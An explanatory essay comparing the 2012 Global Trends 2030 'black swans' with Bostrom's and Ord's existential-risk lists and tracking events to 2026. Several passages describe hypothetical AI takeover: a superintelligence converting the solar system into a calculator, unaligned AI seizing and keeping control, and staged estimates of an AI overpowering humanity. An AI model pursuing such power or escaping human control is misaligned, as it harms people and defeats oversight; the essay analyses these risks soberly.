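# The "black swans" of the US intelligence report Global Trends 2030, compared with lists of existential risks

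## The 2012 report and its eight black swans

*Global Trends 2030* (2012) is a public report on how the world might change over the following 15 to 20 years. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the US intelligence community's body for long-term analysis, wrote it for decision-makers inside and outside government. A table on page xi lists eight "potential black swans", single events that could upset the outlook in the rest of the report. They range from a severe pandemic to a sudden retreat of American power.

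The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean a rare, high-impact event outside normal expectations. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have listed such risks. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. Several of the NIC's entries would count as global catastrophic risks, but at least one, a reformed Iran, is not a risk of harm.

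### The council and its series

The National Intelligence Council dates from 1979 and describes itself as a bridge between the intelligence and policy communities. Its senior analysts come from government, universities and the private sector. The first Global Trends report appeared in 1997 and looked ahead to 2010, according to *Alternative Worlds* in the Claremont Review of Books. New editions came out roughly every four years, usually around the start of a presidential term. The 2012 report was the fifth. *Report on Global Trends Discusses Game Changers* (Garamone, 2012) gives its release date as 10 December 2012, five weeks after Barack Obama's re-election.

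Mathew Burrows, the NIC's counselor, was the principal author. The NIC held meetings in ten American states, took a draft to nearly 20 countries, ran a public blog, and consulted scientists at NASA and the Department of Energy's Sandia and Oak Ridge laboratories. It then sorted the material largely by how certain it was of each part.

Global Trends 2030 first described four "megatrends" that the NIC called virtually certain. Individuals would gain power as poverty fell and middle classes grew. Power would spread from the United States to other countries and to informal networks. Populations would age and move to cities. Demand would rise by about 35 percent for food, 40 percent for water and 50 percent for energy.

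The NIC then listed six "game-changers", which it framed as open questions. Would the world economy break down or prove resilient? Could governments adapt fast enough? Would wars become more common, and would instability in the Middle East and South Asia spread? Would new technologies arrive in time to raise productivity and relieve pressure on resources? Could the United States find new partners and rebuild the international system with them?

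The NIC built four scenarios from the megatrends and game-changers. In "Stalled Engines", its most plausible worst case, the United States turns inward and globalization stalls. In "Fusion", the most plausible best case, China and the United States cooperate. "Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle", a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is a world of big winners and failing states. In "Nonstate World", private groups and networks take the lead on global problems. Some of the black swans appear in these scenarios. In "Stalled Engines", for example, the euro zone quickly falls apart and a deadly virus spreads in Southeast Asia. The NIC left the black swans out of its one-page overview and, apart from the table listing them, gave them only two sentences in the executive summary.

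The series has since ended. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told staff that the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC unit responsible for the reports, would close, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). In its *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's office, ODNI, accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said the draft of a 2025 edition, which Gabbard also scrapped, broke professional standards of analysis. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had ever served a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

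### The eight entries

The first black swan in the table is a severe pandemic. The NIC wrote that nobody can predict which pathogen will next spread to humans, or when or where. It singled out a new respiratory pathogen that passes easily between people and kills or incapacitates more than one percent of its victims. Such an outbreak could leave millions suffering and dying in every part of the world within six months. A disease that just met the one percent threshold and infected a tenth of the 7.1 billion people alive in 2012 would kill or incapacitate about seven million, and humanity has survived disasters on that scale before.

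Under "much more rapid climate change", the NIC wrote that dramatic, unforeseen changes were already happening faster than expected, and that most scientists were not confident they could predict them. Its one example was a sharp shift in the monsoon rains of India and the rest of Asia, which could damage the region's ability to feed itself.

Solar geomagnetic storms, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that follow eruptions on the Sun, could knock out satellites, electric grids and sensitive electronics. The NIC put the average time between crippling storms at less than a century. Such storms are not new, but the danger has grown because the world now depends on electricity.

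The entry on "nuclear war or WMD/cyber attack" (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction) groups together events that differ enormously in how many people they could kill, from an exchange between two nuclear states to a hack by a criminal group. Russia and Pakistan, and potential nuclear powers such as Iran and North Korea, see nuclear weapons as compensation for political and military weakness, which the NIC thought raised the risk of their use. It added that nonstate actors were increasingly likely to attack with cyber tools or WMD. Elsewhere in the report, the NIC judged that any conflict among great powers would almost certainly fall short of a world war, so it probably did not have an all-out nuclear exchange in mind.

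The other four entries are political and economic. The NIC repeated a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that a disorderly Greek exit from the euro could do eight times the damage of the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. Such an exit could also throw the future of the European Union into doubt. China appears under two opposite headings, democracy and collapse. The NIC expected Chinese income to pass $15,000 a head, adjusted for purchasing power, within about five years, and noted that this level often triggers democratization. A democratic China might inspire democratic movements elsewhere, though many experts thought it could also become more nationalistic. An economic collapse in China would cause political unrest there and shock the world economy.

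A more liberal government in Iran might come under public pressure to negotiate an end to sanctions and isolation. If it also gave up its nuclear weapons ambitions and turned to economic modernization, the Middle East would have a better chance of stability. The last black swan is US disengagement. A collapse or sudden retreat of American power would probably bring a long period of "global anarchy", since no other country would be likely to take over as guarantor of the international order.

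None of the eight black swans concerns artificial intelligence. In the executive summary, the NIC considered all of them harmful except two, a democratic China and a reformed Iran. It was less sure about China in a later chapter, where it reported that many experts believed a more democratic China would become more nationalistic, at least in the short to medium term, and that tensions with its neighbors would worsen. The NIC added that Chinese "soft power" could grow over the longer term, once the new political system had settled.

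The NIC gave no probability for any of the eight black swans, though it often used words of likelihood elsewhere in the report. In the table, it used "probably" for the consequences of an American retreat but not for the retreat itself. The closest it came to a probability was the recurrence interval for solar storms, which implies that they are fairly common. If crippling storms strike independently and at a steady rate of one per century, the chance of at least one between 2012 and 2030 is about 16 percent. A shorter interval would make the chance higher.

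### The Oak Ridge workshop

The NIC did not explain how it chose the eight. The closest it came to a selection rule is a box on page 49 titled "Natural Disasters That Might Cause Governments to Collapse". In October 2011 the NIC and Oak Ridge National Laboratory brought together specialists from universities in the United States, Canada and Europe to identify natural disasters that could gravely threaten the United States and other major nations. The participants considered three classes: extinction-level events, potentially fatal scenarios with medium recurrence intervals, and "ordinary" disasters that recur often.

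The participants set aside both ordinary disasters and extinction-level events. Ordinary disasters kill many people and deserve major spending on prevention and recovery, but they do not destabilize nations. Extinction-level events, such as large volcanic eruptions and the impacts of large asteroids or comets, are so rare that something else, such as military defeat or economic collapse, is far more likely to bring down a great nation or civilization first. The participants kept the disasters that were severe enough to bring down nations and likely enough to matter.

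Four kinds of disaster made this shortlist:

- **Failures of staple crops.** Long droughts and crop plagues could cause them, as could volcanic eruptions that are weak but long and rich in sulfur. The Laki eruption in Iceland in 1783–84 lasted only eight months, yet it cooled the hemisphere by 1.0 to 1.5 degrees Celsius and ruined harvests widely.
- **Tsunamis in particular places**, above all Tokyo and the Atlantic coast of the United States. A wave from an earthquake near Puerto Rico would reach the East Coast in an hour and a half, and the NIC put the chance of another massive earthquake there within the century at more than 10 percent.
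- **The loss of soil**, which modern agriculture erodes at least 10 to 20 times faster than it forms.
- **Solar geomagnetic storms.**

Only the solar storms reappear as their own entry in the table on page xi, in almost the same words. Crop failure appears indirectly, through the monsoons. The tsunamis and soil loss are missing, and the NIC gave no reason. It may have left out soil loss because it described its black swans as discrete events and soil loss is gradual, but that would not explain the missing tsunamis. The NIC may have thought a Puerto Rico earthquake too unlikely, since a 10 percent chance spread evenly over the century comes to about 2 percent by 2030, but this is a guess.

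The workshop's rule covered only natural disasters, so it does not apply to the entries on the euro, Iran or American power, and the box does not mention pandemics. The only criterion given for these entries is the table's heading, which describes them as the events with "the greatest disruptive impact".

### The case for the NIC's choices

It was reasonable for the NIC to leave out the rarest catastrophes, because it was looking only 15 to 20 years ahead. A disaster that strikes once in a million years has about a 1 in 55,000 chance of occurring between 2012 and 2030. A crippling solar storm has at least a 1 in 6 chance, based on the NIC's own recurrence interval. An official with a limited budget and a few years in office has good reason to look at the electric grid first.

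The report was also written for people who run governments. They answer for the survival and standing of particular states, and a state can fall to events that leave most of humanity unharmed. For them, the breakup of the euro zone belongs on the same list as a pandemic because each would require decisions within days. The NIC also favored harms that governments can do something about. It wrote that solar storms would remain a large-scale threat until "cures" were in place, which implies that cures exist. In the opening letter, NIC chairman Christopher Kojm wrote that the project aimed to encourage long-term planning, so that bad futures do not come about and good ones are more likely.

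This defense holds if the question is what might soon bring down a nation. The workshop compares asteroids with military defeat as if human extinction and the fall of a great power differed only in likelihood. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any national collapse would also want to weigh severity, but the rule excludes any event below its likelihood cut-off, however severe.

### Criticism, before and after publication

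Some of the most useful criticism came from an academic study of the four earlier editions, which the NIC commissioned before starting work on the new one. The new edition included the study's main findings near the front. The reviewers thought that the earlier editions had generally predicted the direction of change correctly, with China rising and Russia declining, but had misjudged its speed. China's power had consistently grown faster than forecast. Across the four reports, the reviewers saw a tendency "toward underestimation of the rates of change".

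They also wanted more on crises and discontinuities. They felt that the word "trends" in the titles suggested more continuity than change, and they recommended a framework for understanding how trends, discontinuities and crises relate. Their other requests concerned America's role, the balance between states and nonstate actors, ideology, and the second- and third-order consequences of events. The NIC left its readers to judge how well it had met these requests.

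Global Trends 2030 partly followed the reviewers' advice on discontinuities. Its table lists eight possible shocks but treats each separately, without explaining how, for example, a pandemic might slow the growth of the middle class or a Chinese collapse might hasten an American retreat. The Stalled Engines scenario does combine the euro zone's breakup, the virus and America's turn inward in one story, but this is a single illustration, and the reviewers had recommended a general framework.

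Outside critics objected to the "black swan" label. Defense Media Network, which reprinted all eight entries, lists Taleb's three criteria for a black swan. It surprises the observer, it has a major effect, and people afterwards rationalize it as if they could have seen it coming. Taleb's own examples include the First World War, the internet and the attacks of 11 September 2001. An event that an intelligence body has described in advance does not fit the first criterion well. In *Global Trends 2030*, a post on an Oxfam blog, Green (2013) used Donald Rumsfeld's categories to class the report's shocks as "known unknowns", things we know that we do not know.

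Other critics complained in 2013 that the NIC had never defined "black swan", that climate change and pandemics were too likely to qualify, and that further wild cards were scattered through the text. The report largely supports these complaints. It comes closest to a definition when it describes black swans as "discrete events" that would cause large-scale disruption, which omits rarity and surprise. The climate entry describes changes that were "already" occurring. The pandemic entry assumes that there will be a next pathogen and treats only its identity, timing and location as uncertain. American retreat, another of the black swans, resembles the inward turn in the Stalled Engines scenario, which the NIC called the most plausible worst case. Wild cards outside the list include wheat rust, a crop disease that could do devastating damage (page 35), and tsunamis (page 49).

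The NIC wrote that predicting the future was impossible and that it offered only a framework for thinking, so its loose use of a fashionable term is a small fault. Forecasters still commonly use "black swan" for any event of low probability and high impact, as Open Forum's *Black swan watching* (2026) does. The likelihood of a pandemic also does not make it a mistake to warn officials about one, because it makes preparing more urgent.

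But the label can mislead the people the NIC wanted to reach. An official who takes "black swan" to mean a freak event may give pandemic planning low priority. Rough odds, even in words, would have guarded against that. The refusal to predict does not explain their absence, since Global Trends 2030 also says that China will "probably" have the world's largest economy a few years before 2030.

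## Bostrom's and Ord's lists of existential risks

The specialists at the Oak Ridge workshop set extinction-level events aside because they are so rare. Philosophers who study existential risk start with such events, and they worry far more about new technologies than about asteroids or volcanoes. Two of these philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom published a list of existential risks in 2002. Ord published his own in 2020 and gave each entry a probability.

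### Scope and intensity

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measured a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. Scope is the size of the group in danger, and intensity is how badly each member would suffer. These two make a grid of six cells, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
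| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Only a risk that is both global and terminal counts as existential, because in every other case somebody is left who can recover. Bostrom accepted that a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually rebuild. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify either, though it might be terminal for the cities it hit.

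Bostrom's definition also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. He divided existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly, for example after someone releases an engineered virus. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach "posthumanity", a stage at which technology has greatly extended human abilities. This could happen if civilization collapsed after using up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals. In a "shriek", a posthuman world realizes only a very small part of what is possible and desirable, for example because it is controlled by a single selfish "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly loses the things we value, perhaps because beings that don't spend resources on play outcompete those that do.

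The last three classes depend on a view of what humanity ought to become, but readers who do not share the hope for posthumanity can still accept the first class, bangs, as existential risks. By Bostrom's definition, a world that stayed at today's level of technology forever would be an existential disaster, even if its people were content. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024), a history of the field, traces its first wave to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, and its second to longtermism, an ethical view concerned with creating as much value as possible.

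### The ranking of sudden extinctions

Bostrom ranked eleven bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and made no firm claims for it.

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
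6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accident with a particle accelerator
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom put robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on organic matter at the top of his list. He thought they would be easier to build than to defend against, and hard to regulate because they would need no rare materials or large factories. He was unsure whether nuclear war could kill everyone, but considered that uncertainty enough to make it an existential risk. In his example of a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human is given the harmless task of solving a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

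Bostrom puts asteroids near the end of his list because large impacts are rare. By his figures, a body more than a kilometer across strikes about once in 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, and extinction would probably take a body 3 to 10 kilometers across. He left out supervolcanoes and supernovae because he considered them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

No such record existed for the entries near the top, so their order reflects his guesses about machines that did not yet exist. He ranked superintelligence fourth but also recommended developing it early, because it could help humanity deal with other dangers such as nanotechnology. He called it "misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, but he gave no time frame.

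### The argument for ranking such risks

Societies learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by learning from each one. Nobody could apply the lessons of an existential catastrophe afterwards, so precautions have to work the first time. Bostrom admitted that few institutions can manage this. He also warned that clumsy efforts could backfire, since governments might use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties.

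The other argument concerns the size of the loss. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, took it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving one percent could continue a history that might last another billion years.

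Bostrom estimated that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> people could live lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). From this he derived his "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

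The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they would have existed anyway. Anyone who thinks we do no wrong by failing to create people will leave out most of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The philosopher James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided that it is not too soon. Bostrom replied that other moral views also give reasons to prevent extinction. Robert Adams, for example, held that we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project. Such views make extinction a grave loss, but they do not support the astronomical numbers that let a tiny reduction in risk outweigh almost any other good.

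### Bostrom's restatement of 2013

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom widened the grid so that a risk's scope could extend over many generations or nearly all of them. He also renamed and redefined his classes. In the new version, humanity could go extinct before reaching technological maturity, stagnate permanently below that level, reach it in a badly flawed way, or reach it well but later ruin its prospects. His example of a flawed future is a rich civilization of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody would enjoy the wealth.

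He also argued that human activity accounts for the "great bulk" of existential risk in the foreseeable future. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk from nature in any one century must be small. If it had been 1 percent per century, our species would have had about a 2 in a billion chance of surviving its roughly 2,000 centuries. At 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would have been about 82 percent.

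Bostrom noted that this reasoning may understate natural risks, because only a species that has survived can look back at its record. A more important limit for his list is that humanity has no long record of surviving advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence. Its past survival is therefore no evidence that they are safe, though the lack of a record does not show that the danger is large. Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical" among people who had studied the matter, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgment.

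### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Table 6.1 of the book gives his estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe within the next 100 years.

| Source of catastrophe | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
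| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| *Total natural risk* | *1 in 10,000* |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
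| *Total man-made risk* | *1 in 6* |
| *Total existential risk* | *1 in 6* |

Unaligned AI, Ord's term for highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human interests, contributes more to Ord's total risk estimate than all the other entries combined. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom ranked first, is only one of five dangers under Ord's "other man-made risks", alongside dystopias, aliens, radical scientific experiments and microbes brought back from other planets. Ord counted even "natural" pandemics as partly man-made, because air travel and other changes in society affect how diseases spread.

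Ord's total assumes that humanity will recognize these dangers and take serious steps against them. If it carried on as usual, he thought the risk would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3.

Ord started his estimate for AI from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task have about a 1 in 2 chance of arriving within a century. His 1 in 10 figure therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if they arrive. He thought this plausible because such agents could displace humans as the most powerful beings on Earth, and nobody yet knew how to give them human values.

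Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and said each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020), who admired the book, found even this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He also could not tell what the AI figure covered. Ord wrote mainly about an AI system that seizes control, but also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines, and the table has no separate entry for either.

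### Ord's later revisions

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed how four of the biggest risks had changed in the four years since the book came out. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer on the worst path for emissions, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less likely. In a later comment below the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited*, a commenter, apparently Ord, suggested that "mixed" might be a better summary, given a long run of record heat.

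Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026. A foundation that had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had also withdrawn.

Ord saw large changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, some that lowered the risk and some that raised it. Scientists had developed Covid vaccines within a year, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. In AI, language models had replaced game-playing systems as the leading technology. These models learn a great deal about human values from their training text. They are not inherently agents, but Ord expected people to turn them into agents, which has since happened. Governments had begun to take the danger from AI seriously, but the largest technology companies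 had begun racing each other to develop it.

### The dispute over the numbers

The largest figures in Ord's table rest on judgment, because there are no past AI takeovers to count, whereas astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions. One critic of the book complained that Ord had not explained how he derived these figures, which made them almost impossible to check. Ord wrote that they reflected more than the evidence and arguments in his chapters.

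The critic instead broke each catastrophe into stages and multiplied the probabilities. For AI, the critic agreed with Ord that there was about an even chance of machines outperforming humans within a century. The critic then gave a 10 percent chance that such a system could overpower humanity, 10 percent that it would have a reason to, and 10 percent that it would cause extinction or keep control permanently. The product is 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. The two disagree only about what would happen once such systems arrived. Ord's figure implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe at that point, while the critic's implies a 1 in 1,000 chance.

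In support of these low numbers, the critic argued that taking power requires more than intelligence, since conquerors such as Genghis Khan rose by winning loyalty and taking over existing organizations. An AI system also might not pursue a single goal without limit, and its aims might change after it took power. For engineered pandemics, the critic multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got 2 in a million. A pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to leave fewer than 7,000 alive, and the Black Death killed up to half of Europe's population without ending civilization there.

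Setting out the stages makes it easier to see where people disagree. But it also tends to produce low estimates, because the product of several cautious guesses soon approaches zero. If an AI system had an even chance of keeping power after seizing it, the critic's figure for AI would rise to 1 in 400. The estimate for pandemics also covers only extinction, whereas Ord's includes a collapse from which survivors never recover.

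In June 2026 another essay discussed whether the top estimates might be 50,000 times too high because of the "optimizer's curse", which means that the highest of many uncertain estimates are likely to be too high, since errors help to put them at the top.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a larger test of opinion, a tournament held between June and October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants forecast global risks and dozens of shorter-term developments, exchanged arguments, and could earn money for persuading others.

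The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1 percent. For extinction from AI, the median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Both are well below Ord's 10 percent, although his figure also includes catastrophes that people survive and covers about 20 more years. Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, while Ord put existential catastrophe from AI at 100 times as likely as from nuclear war.

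Months of argument changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 11 AI skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI for a follow-up to find out what drove the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes this follow-up.

Neither group's median is a neutral standard. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. The wording of questions can also greatly affect estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording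 would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports results for the 38 of the 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

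Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well held no distinctive views about long-term risk, so the results do not show that the experts are closer to the truth about extinction. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AI with broadly human-level abilities, or AI that transforms society, would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI more than quadrupled. But four times 0.38 percent is only about 1.5 percent, half the experts' median, so faster progress would not obviously close the gap between the two groups.

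Ord had anticipated readers who would put the risk from AI at 1 in 100. He argued that it does not take much evidence to move someone from there to 1 in 10, and that AI would be a key global priority at either level. The tournament gives this argument some support, since the superforecasters put the risk at about 1 in 260 but still joined the experts in naming AI as a priority for additional resources.

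The reply is weaker against an estimate of 1 in 2,000, half of Ord's figure for nuclear war. It also does not defend his larger claim that humanity is at a "precipice", a short period of danger too great to survive for many centuries. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16 percent. If the critic's figures for AI and engineered pandemics replace Ord's, the total risk falls to about 1 in 18 per century, and the chance of lasting ten centuries rises to about 56 percent. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the "unforeseen" and "other" entries, for which the evidence is weakest.

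## The lists compared, and what has happened since 2012

Only three of the eight black swans (the pandemic, climate change and nuclear war) have a counterpart on both Bostrom's list and Ord's. The table below shows how the two philosophers treat each of the eight, and what happened in the 14 years to December 2026.

| Black swan | Treatment by Bostrom or Ord | Events since 2012 | Has it occurred? |
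|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | Ord: 1 in 10,000 per century if natural, 1 in 30 if engineered | COVID-19 | Yes |
| Much more rapid climate change | Bostrom calls moderate warming endurable; Ord: 1 in 1,000 | Record heat in 2024, but no failure of the Asian monsoon | Partly |
| Euro/EU collapse | Bostrom calls even major global recessions endurable | Greece kept the euro; Britain left the EU | No |
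| A democratic or collapsed China | On neither list | Tighter one-party rule and slower growth | No |
| A reformed Iran | On neither list | A nuclear deal in 2015, a war in 2026 | No |
| Nuclear war or WMD/cyber attack | Bostrom ranks nuclear holocaust second but excludes a smaller exchange; Ord: 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war | Chemical attacks and costly cyberattacks, but no nuclear war | Partly |
| Solar geomagnetic storms | Bostrom excludes solar flares as too unlikely to be terminal | A severe storm in May 2024 that did little lasting damage | No |
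| US disengagement | On neither list | Withdrawal from some institutions, war with Iran | Not as the NIC described it |

### The pandemic

COVID-19 fits the NIC's description closely. The virus was new, attacked the respiratory system and spread easily. Chinese authorities reported the first cluster of cases on 31 December 2019. Six months later, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted more than 10 million cases and about half a million deaths, in almost every country. The NIC had written of millions "suffering and dying" in less than six months. The illness spread as fast as it had feared, though deaths rose somewhat more slowly. Governments have since reported about 7 million deaths in total, but the true number is higher. WHO estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 alone than would normally have died in those years.

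Before vaccines, COVID-19 probably killed a little under 1 percent of the people it infected in most countries, and more where the population was old. Deaths alone put it at or just below the NIC's threshold of 1 percent. But the NIC also counted victims whom the disease "incapacitates", and including hospital admissions puts COVID-19 above the threshold.

The NIC acknowledged in the 2021 edition of Global Trends that earlier editions had foreseen new diseases and even imagined pandemics, but had lacked a full picture of how disruptive one could be. The warning also led to little preparation. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) argued in *Geopolitical Forecasting* that the early failure to anticipate and prepare for the virus, despite signs that a pandemic was likely, led to hundreds of thousands of American deaths.

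Ord would class most of this as natural pandemics, which he considers more than 300 times less likely than engineered ones to end in existential catastrophe. The NIC's entry doesn't separate the two. It describes a pathogen that starts "spreading to humans", which suggests an animal virus. The NIC did expect individuals and small groups to gain access to "bioterror weaponry", but it listed this under its megatrends, and an engineered plague would have to go under WMD in the table. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Even a laboratory origin would be weak evidence about the case that worries Ord most, a pathogen engineered to be far deadlier than anything in nature.

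### Climate, storms and weapons

The climate has continued to warm, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but the abrupt change that the NIC had in mind has not happened. Its example was a sudden change in the monsoon that would leave Asia unable to feed itself. Monsoon floods killed more than 1,700 people in Pakistan in 2022, but India harvests considerably more grain than it did in 2012.

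The geomagnetic storm of 10 and 11 May 2024 was the strongest in about 20 years. It disturbed the satellite signals that farmers use to steer tractors, and operators had to correct the orbits of many satellites. But power grids kept working, so it wasn't the "crippling" storm the NIC described. A much larger solar eruption narrowly missed the Earth in July 2012, five months before the NIC published its report. It crossed the Earth's orbit at a point the planet had passed about a week earlier.

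Bostrom dismissed solar flares only as a cause of extinction, so his view is compatible with the NIC's entry on the electric grid.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the danger has grown in roughly the way the NIC described. Vladimir Putin raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. The United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 2012 the NIC still called North Korea a potential nuclear aspirant, although the country had already carried out two nuclear tests.

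The rest of the entry has come true several times. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, and the Islamic State used mustard gas. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. None of these attacks upset the world order. The entry was almost certain to come partly true because it covered both computer viruses and war between nuclear states, so its partial success is little evidence of good forecasting.

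### The political entries

Greece came close to leaving the euro in the summer of 2015. Its banks shut for three weeks and its voters rejected the terms of a bailout, but the government accepted a new loan about a week after the vote. Because Greece stayed, the McKinsey estimate of the damage from a Greek exit remains untested. The euro zone has grown from 17 members in 2012 to 21. Britain, which never used the euro, voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in 2020. It is the only member state to have left.

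China passed the NIC's income threshold of $15,000 per person in the second half of the 2010s, about when the NIC expected, and did not become more democratic. Its legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023. A slump in the property market has slowed the economy since 2021, but officially reported growth was about 5 percent in 2024. The NIC had said only that this income level is "often" a trigger for democratization, so one exception does not refute that claim.

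Iran at first moved towards the reform that the NIC had listed as a hopeful black swan. Its voters elected the relatively moderate Hassan Rouhani in 2013, and in 2015 his government accepted limits on Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. Large protests broke out in January 2026, but the security forces stayed loyal to the government, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

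On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records that the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that eight days later a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* (2026) reports that the war closed the Strait of Hormuz and by June had caused oil shocks worldwide and changed forecasts of global growth.

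In June the two governments signed a memorandum whose terms resembled the NIC's black swan. Iran reaffirmed that it would not pursue nuclear weapons, and the United States promised gradual sanctions relief and help with reconstruction, according to The Week's *‘End of war’* (2026). But bombing had produced these terms, whereas the NIC had imagined a liberal government responding to its own public. By August, fighting had resumed and talks had stopped, the House of Commons Library reported. Mediators have since revived contacts. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) described several days of talks in early November that changed the proposals without a breakthrough. A week later President Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

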